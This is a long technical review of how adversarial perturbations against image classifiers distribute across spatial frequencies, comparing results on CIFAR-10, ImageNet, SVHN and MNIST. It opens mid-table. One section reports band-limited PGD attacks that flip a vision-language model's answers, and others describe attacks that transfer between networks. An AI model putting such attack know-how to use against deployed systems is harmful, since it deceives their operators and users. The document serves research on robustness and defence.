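| daa and dad | 90.7% | 264 | 2.42 |
| All three | 99.5% | 235 | 2.35 |

If the attack uses the same band names, the fourth row shows an attack on the highest quarter of the frequencies that succeeded on nine images in ten. Attacking the lowest eighth worked better, with fewer queries and a smaller perturbation, so this network appears more vulnerable at low frequencies, at least to random search. Combining the bands raised the success rate further but made the perturbations larger than those in aaa alone.

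### Low against high on vision-language models

The band-limited PGD test in *Same Answer, Different Representations* used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, and 400 multiple-choice questions about images. With a budget of 8/255, the results were almost the same for each band:

| Perturbation | "ASR" | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
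| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changed its answer, even if the new answer was correct. ASR normally stands for attack success rate, but the paper doesn't define it. It may be the share of questions the model answered wrongly after the attack, including those it had already got wrong. It can hardly be the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, because in the paper's main experiments the model answered only about 62% correctly without an attack.

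The low and high bands differ by 13 questions on the ASR and by 3 on the flip rate, too few to rank them. The flip rates are also close to 100%, so a smaller budget might have revealed a difference. In a separate test, random noise changed about half of the answers whether it was low-frequency, high-frequency or unrestricted, so many of the flips under PGD may not have required a carefully chosen perturbation. The result is good evidence that either band is enough for an attack at 8/255, but not that the model is equally sensitive to both.

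Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed a budget of about 16/255 to match high-frequency attacks at 2/255. Some of this eightfold gap may come from the size of the bands. One of their low bands runs from 0 to 30, which would cover about 6% of the waves in a 224-pixel image. A linear model equally sensitive to all waves would need an L2 perturbation about four times as long in that band as in the full spectrum. CLIP is probably more sensitive to higher frequencies, but by less than a factor of eight.

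The more useful frequency band for an attack also depends on the architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* filtered perturbations after they were generated and found that they harmed convolutional networks mainly through middle and high frequencies, and vision transformers mainly through low and middle ones.

### An attack without a fixed band

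In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers shouldn't choose a frequency band in advance. Most frequency-based attacks insert a transform and a mask into PGD but keep the usual pixel budget. The mask is then a guess about the model's weaknesses that nothing in the optimisation problem justifies.

Their attack builds the transform into the budget instead:

max L(h(x + δ; θ), y)  subject to  δᵀMδ ≤ ε²

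The matrix M comes from a Gabor frame, a collection of short waves that each cover only part of the image. The frame has more waves than it needs to represent an image, so the waves overlap, and weights keep near-duplicates from dominating the perturbation budget. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid, which extends further in some directions than in others. PGD searches within this ellipsoid and can combine any frequencies.

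The attack transferred well between networks. The table gives average success rates on networks other than the one used to make the perturbation. F-PGD is PGD with a Fourier mask. The defended networks include adversarially trained ones.

| Dataset and target | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
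| CIFAR-100, standard | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

Kouni and colleagues matched the budgets only by volume, scaling the ellipsoid to the same volume as the set of perturbations available to the other attacks, which had L∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. In thousands of dimensions, an ellipsoid can have the same volume as a ball and be ten times as long in half of its directions if it is a tenth as long in the others. An attacker will favour the long directions, so the Gabor perturbations may be much larger than the L∞ ones. This difference in size could explain part of the Gabor attack's advantage, especially against defended networks.

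The experiments show that an attack can transfer well without a fixed choice of high or low frequencies. Kouni and colleagues did not run their own attack with only the low or only the high frequencies, so the experiments don't show that such a choice makes an attack worse.

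## What CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other datasets show

Standard-trained networks respond mainly to low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, and mainly to low frequencies on MNIST and SVHN. CIFAR-10 is the exception among the datasets researchers have compared. Standard-trained networks there respond to almost the whole spectrum, and in several tests somewhat more to high frequencies. Much of the early evidence that adversarial perturbations are inherently high-frequency came from CIFAR-10, but these differences make it a poor guide to such perturbations in general.

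### Gradients and attacks on single frequencies

Maiya and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The large values in the gradient spectra were towards the high frequencies for CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies for TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The pattern was the same for VGG-16, which has a different architecture, and for an L2 attack instead of the L∞ one.

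Maiya and colleagues got similar results when they restricted PGD to one of the 64 tile frequencies at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness*, a later version of the same work, states that CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which high-frequency attacks did more damage than low-frequency ones. Maiya and colleagues also restricted AutoAttack to bands of 16 frequencies and found the same trends. For this test they used a slightly smaller budget on CIFAR-10, presumably because the usual one left too little accuracy to compare the bands.

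The comparison between frequencies is fair within each dataset because every attack could set the same number of coefficients. Leakage from the L∞ attack should only blur the differences. On CIFAR-10, where high frequencies do more damage, a low-frequency attack that leaks into them becomes stronger, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

Maiya and colleagues also repeated Zifan Wang and colleagues' test, which removes one frequency at a time from clean images. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the networks depended most on low frequencies, which this measure tends to favour anyway.

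### Training without the lowest frequencies

Maiya and colleagues also tested how much learning the task depends on each frequency band. During training, they set a random share of the frequencies in one band to zero, then tested the network on unmodified images. They trained 36 networks per dataset, one for each combination of four bands and nine drop rates. The table gives the approximate loss of accuracy when they dropped 90% of the lowest band, frequencies 0 to 15.

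| Dataset | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Classes | Tiles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 4×4 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 200 | 8×8 |
| ImageNet | 35 | 1,000 | 28×28 |

Dropping most of the highest band, frequencies 48 to 63, had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

These losses are in accuracy on ordinary images, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. The lowest band also holds very different content in each dataset. It includes the average brightness of every 8×8 tile, and these averages form a thumbnail with one pixel per tile. For an ImageNet photograph, the thumbnail has 28×28 pixels, as many as an MNIST digit, and can show roughly what is in the scene, while for a CIFAR-10 image it has only 4×4 pixels and shows hardly anything. Losing the band should therefore reduce accuracy more on larger images. The number of classes may matter too,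 since telling 1,000 classes apart probably requires more of the available information than telling ten apart.

### Margins on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet, so an attacker restricted to the highest frequencies needs a much larger perturbation than one restricted to the lowest. On CIFAR-10, the margins were nearly even across the spectrum.

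The main results come from a LeNet on MNIST, a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the network changed along with the dataset. To check whether the choice of network mattered, the researchers also measured a ResNet-18 on MNIST, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a VGG-16 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The trend was similar for all networks trained on the same dataset. It also held for off-diagonal groups of DCT coefficients, which combine a low frequency in one direction with a high frequency in the other.

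Only the shapes of the curves are comparable between datasets. A group of 8×8 coefficients covers about 6% of the spectrum of a CIFAR-10 image, while the 16×16 groups in the ImageNet comparison of networks cover only 0.5%, and this difference alone makes the ImageNet margins longer.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the pattern through discriminative features, the properties of the training data that help tell the classes apart. They argue that a network creates decision boundaries only along directions where it has found such features. On this view, CIFAR-10 networks use features across the whole spectrum, while MNIST and ImageNet networks mostly use low-frequency ones. They tested the explanation by retraining networks on images with altered spectra.

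### Is CIFAR-10 high-frequency or flat?

The even margins on CIFAR-10 conflict less than they appear to with the high-frequency gradients that Maiya and colleagues found. Their maps only rank the frequencies, so a slight preference can look like a strong one.

Direct measurements of perturbations also suggest a nearly flat spectrum. Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations and described the perturbations for the standard-trained model as uniformly distributed across frequencies. They also wrote that these perturbations are more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images, which is true of any flat spectrum. These two descriptions help explain why later papers cite the work both for and against the high-frequency claim.

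Krishnamachari and colleagues report that standard-trained ResNet-50 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10. Their ring sums would rise with frequency even if the gradient's spectrum were flat, but their test with single waves of equal size avoids this problem. In that test, the CIFAR-10 network made the most errors at middle to high frequencies. These results suggest that CIFAR-10 networks use the whole spectrum but rely somewhat more on its upper part.

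On SVHN, which has images of the same size, the same type of network was most sensitive to low frequencies. The ring sums make this result more convincing because low-frequency rings contain few waves, so a peak there must reflect a strong bias toward low frequencies. In the single-wave test, most errors also occurred at low to middle frequencies.

### Reconciling the results on ImageNet

The ImageNet heat map of Yin and colleagues seems to contradict the results above. A standard-trained ResNet-50 made many errors on images with added waves of any but the lowest frequencies, which suggests that it is sensitive to a broad range of frequencies, including high ones.

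However, the map covers only the central 63×63 square, which goes up to 31 of 112 cycles per image and contains about 8% of the waves. In the tile numbering of Maiya and colleagues, almost all of this square would fall in the lowest of four bands. "All but the lowest frequencies" therefore means all but the lowest part of a range that they would call low.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had already mapped the whole ImageNet spectrum. They added one wave at a time, with an L∞ size of 20/255, and counted how often it changed the predictions of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet, a VGG-16 and a GoogLeNet. The networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. If Yin and colleagues' map had extended to 112 cycles, it would probably have shown errors becoming less common again towards the edges.

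The effect at the most sensitive frequencies was large. Tsuzuku and Sato chose the single wave that worked best on average over the four networks and added it to every image:

| Network | Predictions changed by random noise | Predictions changed by one wave |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 68.5% |
| VGG-16 | 19.7% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet | 16.7% | 63.5% |

Both the noise and the wave had an L∞ limit of 20/255, which is large, but the attack needed no gradients and did not adapt the wave to the image.

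The findings conflict somewhat at the very lowest frequencies. The heat map of Yin and colleagues shows few errors there, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found small margins in their low-frequency groups. Differences between the two measures could explain this. The heat map is made by adding one wave at a time with a random sign, whereas the margin search combines many waves and fits them to each image. The lowest group of 16×16 coefficients also reaches 7.5 cycles per image, so it may include waves outside the robust centre of the heat map.

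Krishnamachari and colleagues found that standard-trained ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. A flat gradient summed over rings would have peaked at 112 cycles per image. The actual peak was at a lower frequency, so the average wave near the top of the range has less effect than the average wave lower down. The pattern varied by architecture, with Inception-v3 more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer sensitive to middle and high ones.

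They use the middle peak to explain why low-frequency attacks did not easily fool the undefended ImageNet networks that Sharma and colleagues tested. This explanation is incomplete because the low-frequency mask in that study, though less effective than an unrestricted attack, was more effective than middle- and high-frequency masks of the same size. Most of the sensitivity can lie in the middle of the spectrum simply because there are more waves there, even if each low-frequency wave has a greater effect.

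The same distinction matters for the most recent evidence that perturbations are high-frequency. Shao and colleagues found in 2026 that the power of PGD perturbations against ImageNet networks rose towards high frequencies at budgets of 3/255, 4/255 and 5/255. Their paper is inconsistent about whether they summed or averaged the power in each ring. If they summed it, the curve would rise whenever the power per wave fell more slowly than 1/f. The octave from 56 to 112 cycles has four times as many waves as the octave below, so it would hold twice as much total power even if each of its waves had only half as much.

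ImageNet perturbations can therefore have most of their energy at high frequencies even though the networks are more sensitive to each low-frequency wave than to each high-frequency one. If Shao and colleagues instead averaged the power, their result would contradict that of Maiya and colleagues.

### A constraint that helps on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10

If a dataset determines which frequencies a network relies on, a defence that targets certain frequencies should work on some datasets and fail on others. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), using SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, their own set of 224-pixel ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes.

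They first made heat maps for the two datasets of 32-pixel images, using waves of the same size. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the SVHN network was sensitive to low but not high frequencies. This agrees with the results of Krishnamachari and colleagues.

They then trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and its filtered versions, by minimising

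L(x, y) + λ₁ ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂ ‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²

L is the ordinary training loss, f gives the logits, and x_low and x_high are low-pass and high-pass versions of the image. Setting λ₂ to zero leaves only the low-frequency constraint, which encourages the network to base its decision on coarse structure. The table gives the best accuracy across all the filter settings tested, under an L∞ PGD attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255).

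| Dataset | Low-frequency constraint only | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The benefit of filtering depended on the cutoff as well as the dataset. On SVHN, accuracy under attack was 41% with a filter that kept frequencies up to about 6 cycles per image, but 0% with a weaker filter that kept frequencies up to about 10. On CIFAR-10, no cutoff helped, though some networks reached up to 11% when high frequencies were also removed from the images.

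Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the low-frequency constraint works when a network already relies mostly on low frequencies and is insensitive to high ones. SVHN meets both conditions, but CIFAR-10 does not. The constraint might also fail because it trains a network to ignore the faint fine detail in clean images, while an attacker can add much stronger detail. It also does not limit the network's response to low-frequency changes.

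The failure on Small ImageNet is harder to fit with the other ImageNet results. One might expect a network that relies mainly on low to middle frequencies to benefit at least a little. The perturbation budget was nearly twice the usual 4/255 for images of this size, which may have hidden a small benefit. The network was also a MobileNetV2, a compact design that none of the other comparisons used.

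The results with both constraints suggest that the middle of the spectrum may matter. In the best setting for Small ImageNet, the low-pass filter kept frequencies up to about 40 cycles per image and the high-pass filter kept those above about 20. Both filtered images therefore contained the band from about 20 to 40 cycles, and a network could satisfy both constraints by relying on it. The filters also overlapped in the best settings for SVHN and CIFAR-10, but another overlapping pair gave 0% on SVHN, so overlap alone is not enough.

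### What the transfer tests show

Bernhard and colleagues also tested whether perturbations transfer between an ordinary network and networks trained only on filtered images. They used a gradient attack designed for transfer, again with a budget of 0.03. The main trends were similar on all three datasets.

Perturbations made on the ordinary network worked well against networks that used only high frequencies. Accuracy fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet, and it hardly depended on how many low frequencies the filter removed. Ordinary perturbations must therefore contain high-frequency components that can fool a network on their own. These components were least effective on Small ImageNet, which fits the finding that high frequencies matter less on ImageNet.

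Perturbations made on the high-frequency networks transferred less well to the ordinary network as the filter became stricter. Bernhard and colleagues infer that, to be effective, perturbations must use a wide part of the spectrum, not only high frequencies.

This inference is weak, because the source network changed along with the permitted frequencies. On Small ImageNet, transfer was already poor when the filter removed only a 10×10 square from the centre of the spectrum, so the attack could still use 99.8% of the frequencies. A more likely explanation is that a network trained without the coarsest structure learns different features, and perturbations aimed at those features do not fool an ordinary network. A direct test would attack the ordinary network with only high frequencies, and such attacks have succeeded on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

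As the filter removed more detail, adversarial perturbations also transferred less well in both directions between the ordinary network and those trained on low-pass images. Bernhard and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of network share mostly robust features. Again, though, networks trained on very blurred images may simply have less in common with an ordinary network.

### Differences in network and budget

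Most of these studies changed other things besides the dataset. The table lists the networks and the size of the perturbations or added waves. ImageNet here includes TinyImageNet and Small ImageNet.

| Study | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues, main attacks | ResNet-18, 8/255 | ResNet-18, 4/255 |
| Yin and colleagues, heat maps | Wide ResNet-28-10, L2 length 4 | ResNet-50, L2 length 15.7 |
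| Tsuzuku and Sato, heat maps | Four networks, 10/255 | Four networks, 20/255 |
| Bernhard and colleagues, constraints | Wide ResNet-28-8, 0.03 | MobileNetV2, 0.03 |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues, gradients | ResNet-50, no budget | ResNet-50 and others, no budget |
| *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* | ResNet-18, 8/255 | ResNet-18, 8/255 |

Whether CIFAR-10 or ImageNet had the larger perturbation budget depends on how the budget is measured. Maiya and colleagues allowed each pixel of an ImageNet image to change half as much as a pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. But ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels, so the longest permitted perturbation had an L2 length of about 6.1, compared with 1.7 on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the smaller per-pixel limit and the larger image cancel out, so the maximum L2 length is the same as on CIFAR-10. The networks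 for those two datasets still differed in their frequency bias, so a difference in L2 length can't be the whole explanation.

The heat maps have a similar problem, because the waves that Yin and colleagues added changed a typical pixel about 1.8 times as much on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Larger waves cause errors at more frequencies, which could make the CIFAR-10 network look more broadly sensitive than it is.

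*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* removes these differences by using a ResNet-18 and a PGD budget of 8/255 throughout. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part of a finished perturbation did more damage than a low-frequency part with the same number of coefficients. The low-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and low frequencies caused most of the damage on TinyImageNet. Filtering a finished perturbation is a weaker test than a band-limited attack, but this comparison between datasets is better controlled than most.

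The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that networks for both datasets were most sensitive to high frequencies. The heat maps in *A Spectral Perspective* also look similar for the two datasets, with sensitivity at both ends of the spectrum. If CIFAR-100 networks are about equally sensitive to low and high frequencies, small differences between the tests could determine which end appears to matter more.

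The choice of attack may be another source of disagreement. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples Exploiting Frequency-Based Analysis* (2021) compares six classic attacks on three datasets. The spectra of successful perturbations varied between datasets, and the perturbations were stronger in the bands that reduced accuracy most. The researchers use these differences to explain why earlier studies of low and high frequencies contradicted one another. In 2018, Tsuzuku and Sato also found that the energy of FGSM perturbations was concentrated at the frequencies to which a network was sensitive, and that these frequencies differed between datasets and architectures.

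### Spectra from 2026

More recent networks show a similar difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang and colleagues plot the spectra of PGD perturbations against three kinds of model on each dataset: a standard-trained network, an adversarially trained one, and a linear classifier that uses a diffusion model's internal features. The standard-trained ImageNet network, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, relied less on high frequencies than the standard-trained CIFAR-10 network. It also relied more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models did.

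This comparison is also limited because it used only one standard-trained network per dataset and different perturbation budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The spectra were rescaled, so they can be compared by shape but not by magnitude. The result agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations against the classifier that used diffusion features had less high-frequency content than those against the standard-trained network, and looked more like those against the adversarially trained one. The classifier was also more robust to small perturbations than the standard-trained network, although its training included no adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model relies less on fine detail because it learned from partly noisy images. A model therefore doesn't have to depend on high frequencies to classify CIFAR-10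 images.

On ImageNet, the diffusion model worked on images compressed by an encoder, so the attack also had to pass through that encoder. Huang and colleagues note that the encoder may have affected the spectrum, which makes the diffusion results on the two datasets hard to compare.

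## Whether the data cause the difference

The training data explain much of the difference between datasets. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image, the frequencies at which the networks were vulnerable largely swapped too. Filtering the training images also changes which frequencies are vulnerable. However, networks don't use some frequencies that carry plenty of information about the class, so the data alone don't determine which frequencies perturbations occupy.

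### Boundaries and discriminative features

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks place this boundary close to the data only along discriminative features, and that other changes barely affect their output. If so, the shortest adversarial perturbation should consist mostly of discriminative features, and it should be low-frequency in datasets where those features are.

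The features that distinguish classes in real images are unknown, so the researchers first tested this on their artificial data, in which one of 100 dimensions separates the classes and the rest are noise. A random rotation mixed the dimensions so that the useful direction did not match any single input. The researchers trained a network with ten hidden layers and, as a control, a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary.

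| Directions the attack could use | Median margin, deep network | Median margin, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All 99 other directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three directions orthogonal to the useful one | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The contrast between 2.5 and 102 supports the hypothesis but overstates how insensitive the network is to the useless directions, because the larger figure covers only three of them. An attacker who could combine all 99 would need a perturbation about five times as long as one along the useful direction. If the network were linear with these margins, the shortest unrestricted perturbation would have about 96% of its energy in the useful direction.

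The margins in useless directions are finite partly because noise in a finite sample correlates slightly with the labels by chance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier. Its weight on the useful direction grows in proportion to the number of training examples, while its weight on each useless direction grows only with the square root of that number. But logistic regression had a margin three times as large as the network's across the 99 useless directions, so chance correlations can't be the whole explanation, and some of the network's sensitivity must come from the network itself.

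### Swapping low and high frequencies

On MNIST and ImageNet, ordinary networks have small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. This could reflect the images, or convolutional networks might respond weakly to high frequencies whatever the images contain. To separate the two explanations, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the spectrum of every image and trained new networks on the results:

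x′ = D⁻¹( flip( D(x) ) )

Here D is the DCT of the whole image, and the flip reverses the grid of coefficients horizontally and vertically. In an N×N image, the coefficient at position (i, j) moves to (N − 1 − i, N − 1 − j), so the lowest frequency becomes the highest. The flip loses no information and leaves the L2 distance between any two images unchanged.

On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins at high and low frequencies largely swapped, leaving the networks most vulnerable at high frequencies. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the change must come from the data. The CIFAR-10 result provides little evidence because the margins were nearly even across frequencies to begin with, so swapping them would change little.

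Adversarially trained networks gave a clearer result on CIFAR-10. Their margins were uneven across frequencies, and the pattern reversed when the images' low and high frequencies were swapped. The perturbations made during training also reversed, with almost all their energy at low frequencies for the original images and at high frequencies for the swapped ones. In this test the researchers also transformed the limits on pixel values, so that the attacker could choose from the same set of perturbations in both cases.

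The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones. The swap preserves all information and distances, so a learning method with no preference for any direction would have produced mirrored margins, apart from random variation. The mismatch therefore points to some influence from the architecture or the training procedure.

The accuracy results support the same conclusion. With swapped images, accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and fell by one to two percentage points on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet it fell from 76% to 68%, though the researchers stopped that training run early and did not tune the settings for swapped images. The largest effect was on robustness. Although the swapped images contained the same information, accuracy under attack for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks fell from 50–55% to 36–42%.

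The swap also does not show which property of the data matters, because it moves both the class information and most of the image's energy to the other end of the spectrum. Networks might be most sensitive wherever images vary most, whether or not that variation helps to tell the classes apart.

### Removing high frequencies from CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 allows a different test because ordinary networks appear to use the whole spectrum of its images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest 16×16 of the 32×32 DCT coefficients in each training image, which removed everything above 7.5 cycles per image in either direction. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images became almost insensitive to high frequencies. For 95% of the test images, the attack needed a perturbation with an L2 length of at least 5.05 in the highest group of frequencies, about three times the greatest L2 length possible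 under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

The network trained on filtered images was still 89.7% accurate on the original images, about three points below a network with ordinary training. But the ordinary DenseNet-121 labelled only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that ordinary networks have decision boundaries at high frequencies, so removing fine detail can push an image across one, while a network that never saw such detail has no boundaries there.

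The drop varied greatly between architectures:

| Network | Ordinary training, original images | Ordinary training, filtered images | Filtered training, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% | 89.7% |

All three networks were trained on the same images, so the data can't explain why the DenseNet depended so much more on fine detail than the VGG did.

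*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports an independent repeat with nearly the same filter. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 46.7% on filtered CIFAR-10 images, close to the 47.0% above. The same test on TinyImageNet, keeping the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, cut accuracy from 60% to 18%. This is an even larger relative loss, although ordinary networks are supposed to rely mainly on low to middle frequencies on that dataset. A sharp drop on filtered images is therefore not specific to CIFAR-10, and it is a poor measure of which frequencies a network prefers. Filtering can remove much of an image at once, whereas the margin measures how small a change is enough to alter the prediction.

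In *A Spectral Perspective*, PGD perturbations against the networks trained on filtered images had more of their energy at low frequencies than those against ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the spectra also showed the outline of the square filter used on the training images. The architecture and the attack were the same, so filtering the training data was enough to change the spectrum of the perturbations.

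Bernhard and colleagues report a similar shift on CIFAR-10. Perturbations against their ordinary network were spread fairly evenly over the spectrum, while those against a network trained on low-pass-filtered images were mostly low-frequency. This evidence is weaker because they placed the low-pass filter in front of the second network during the attack. The gradient had to pass through the filter, which would have removed its high frequencies whatever the network had learned.

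The networks that lost their high-frequency boundaries were still not robust. The ResNet-18 trained on filtered CIFAR-10 images was 92% accurate on the original images but only 0.05% accurate under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations on CIFAR-10, but attacks did not require them, since PGD succeeded with lower frequencies when high ones no longer worked.

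### Boundaries that disappear and return

The low-pass experiment has the same weakness as the swap, because filtering removes the energy at high frequencies along with any class information. A network might become insensitive to those frequencies because they never varied during training. Showing that CIFAR-10's high frequencies are discriminative requires measuring how well a network can classify images from those frequencies alone.

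In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 together, one with only the lowest-frequency 16×16 coefficients and one with only the highest-frequency 16×16. The network labelled 57% of the high-frequency test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. They then trained it for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data) on the low-frequency copy alone, and for another 30 on both copies.

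| Stage of training | Accuracy on low-frequency images | Accuracy on high-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| Low-frequency copy only | 87.8% | 10.0% |
| Both copies again | 86.1% | 59.1% |

The margins at high frequencies became large in the second stage and shrank again in the third. The boundaries disappeared in the second stage even though they had not reduced accuracy on the low-frequency images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that support it. Weight decay, a standard training method that steadily shrinks a network's weights, may have helped erase boundaries that the data no longer supported.

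### Information that networks ignore

Networks do not always place boundaries where the data separate the classes. If they did, MNIST networks should be vulnerable at high frequencies, but they have large margins there. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest 14×14 of the 28×28 frequency coefficients from MNIST and trained a ResNet-18 on what remained. It reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training. The higher frequencies therefore contain nearly all the information needed to recognise a digit, but ordinary MNIST networks hardly use it.

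The same may be true of ImageNet. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier that was 50% accurate on photographs with the low frequencies removed, yet ordinary ImageNet networks have their largest margins at high frequencies. Perturbations must therefore follow the features a network uses, which are only some of those available.

A second artificial dataset shows that a network can make almost no use of a direction that separates the classes. A single narrow gap divided the classes along one direction, while along a second they alternated in widely spaced stripes. Either direction was enough to classify every example. When the gap was narrow enough, the network used the stripes, and its output barely changed along the first direction. Once the gap passed a certain width, the network abruptly switched to the gap and stopped using the stripes, although the gap was still much narrower than the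 spacing between them.

This result also helps with the problem the swap left open. The data varied far more along the stripes than across the gap, so a network that relied on the directions of greatest variation would have kept using the stripes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest instead that training favours solutions in which straight paths connect examples of the same class. They tested this on a fully connected network with artificial data, so it may not explain which frequencies convolutional networks use in photographs.

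The refined explanation could become circular. If small margins are the only sign that a network uses a feature, then the margins along the features it uses are small by definition. The interventions avoid this because they change the data first and then measure the margins. They show that removing or moving features changes the boundaries, but they don't predict which of several informative bands a network will use.

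Which features a network uses depends partly on its architecture. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) describes tests of convolutional networks on artificial datasets, each with a single useful feature at a different Fourier frequency. The networks' performance depended on the feature's frequency, even though a straight boundary could separate the classes in every dataset. The study also found that this bias affects which features networks use on CIFAR-10. *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (2023) links adversarial attacks to implicit bias, the tendency of training to favour some of the many solutions that fit the data equally well.

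### Image size or image content?

CIFAR-10 images differ from ImageNet images in both size and content. Sharma and colleagues found no low-frequency advantage in their CIFAR-10 test, which they attribute to image size. Maiya and colleagues attribute the differences they found to the dataset alone.

Image size could plausibly matter. If recognising an object requires patterns of up to about 16 cycles across the image, a CIFAR-10 network would need its whole spectrum, while an ImageNet network would need only the lowest seventh of the frequencies in each direction. Both networks would then use the same patterns in the scene, even though the CIFAR-10 network would appear to use all frequencies and the ImageNet network only low ones.

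Small image size alone does not explain CIFAR-10's behaviour. SVHN images are also 32 pixels wide, but ordinary networks trained on them are sensitive mainly to low frequencies. Bernhard and colleagues found that the energy of SVHN images is concentrated at low frequencies, while that of CIFAR-10 images is more spread out. When they trained networks on filtered versions of both datasets, accuracy fell much more slowly on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 as they removed more high frequencies, and faster as they removed more low frequencies.

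This is good evidence for the feature explanation, because it measures where the class information lies without using perturbations. That information lies at the same frequencies the networks are sensitive to. Bernhard and colleagues used a different architecture for each dataset, but Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same contrast in sensitivity with a single architecture.

Image size could still matter for photographs of objects, which need more detail than digits. Maiya and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet and TinyImageNet images with a bicubic filter, which computes each new pixel from a weighted average of nearby ones, and training networks on the smaller versions. They report that the gradient spectra stayed much the same. If size were responsible, the spectra should have shifted towards high frequencies and resembled those of CIFAR-10.

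Shrinking an image raises its frequencies in cycles per pixel. A pattern with 8 cycles across a 224-pixel photograph has one cycle every 28 pixels, or about 0.04 cycles per pixel. Shrinking the photograph to 32 pixels keeps the 8 cycles but makes each only 4 pixels long, or 0.25 cycles per pixel. In the 8×8 tiles that Maiya and colleagues use, the pattern moves from the average brightness of each tile to the middle of the frequency range. Patterns of more than 16 cycles no longer fit in the image. A filter may remove them before the image is shrunk; otherwise they show up as false patterns at lower frequencies.

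The resizing result is therefore hard to interpret. If a network kept using the same patterns in the scene, its gradient spectrum should have moved to higher frequencies per pixel as the images shrank. If the spectrum instead stays in place on the tile scale, the network has switched to coarser patterns in the scene. Photographs have similar statistics at many scales, so useful features may exist at whatever scale suits the resolution. The architecture may also bias the network towards certain frequencies per pixel, but it can't be the only cause, because the same ResNet-18 behaves differently on CIFAR-10.

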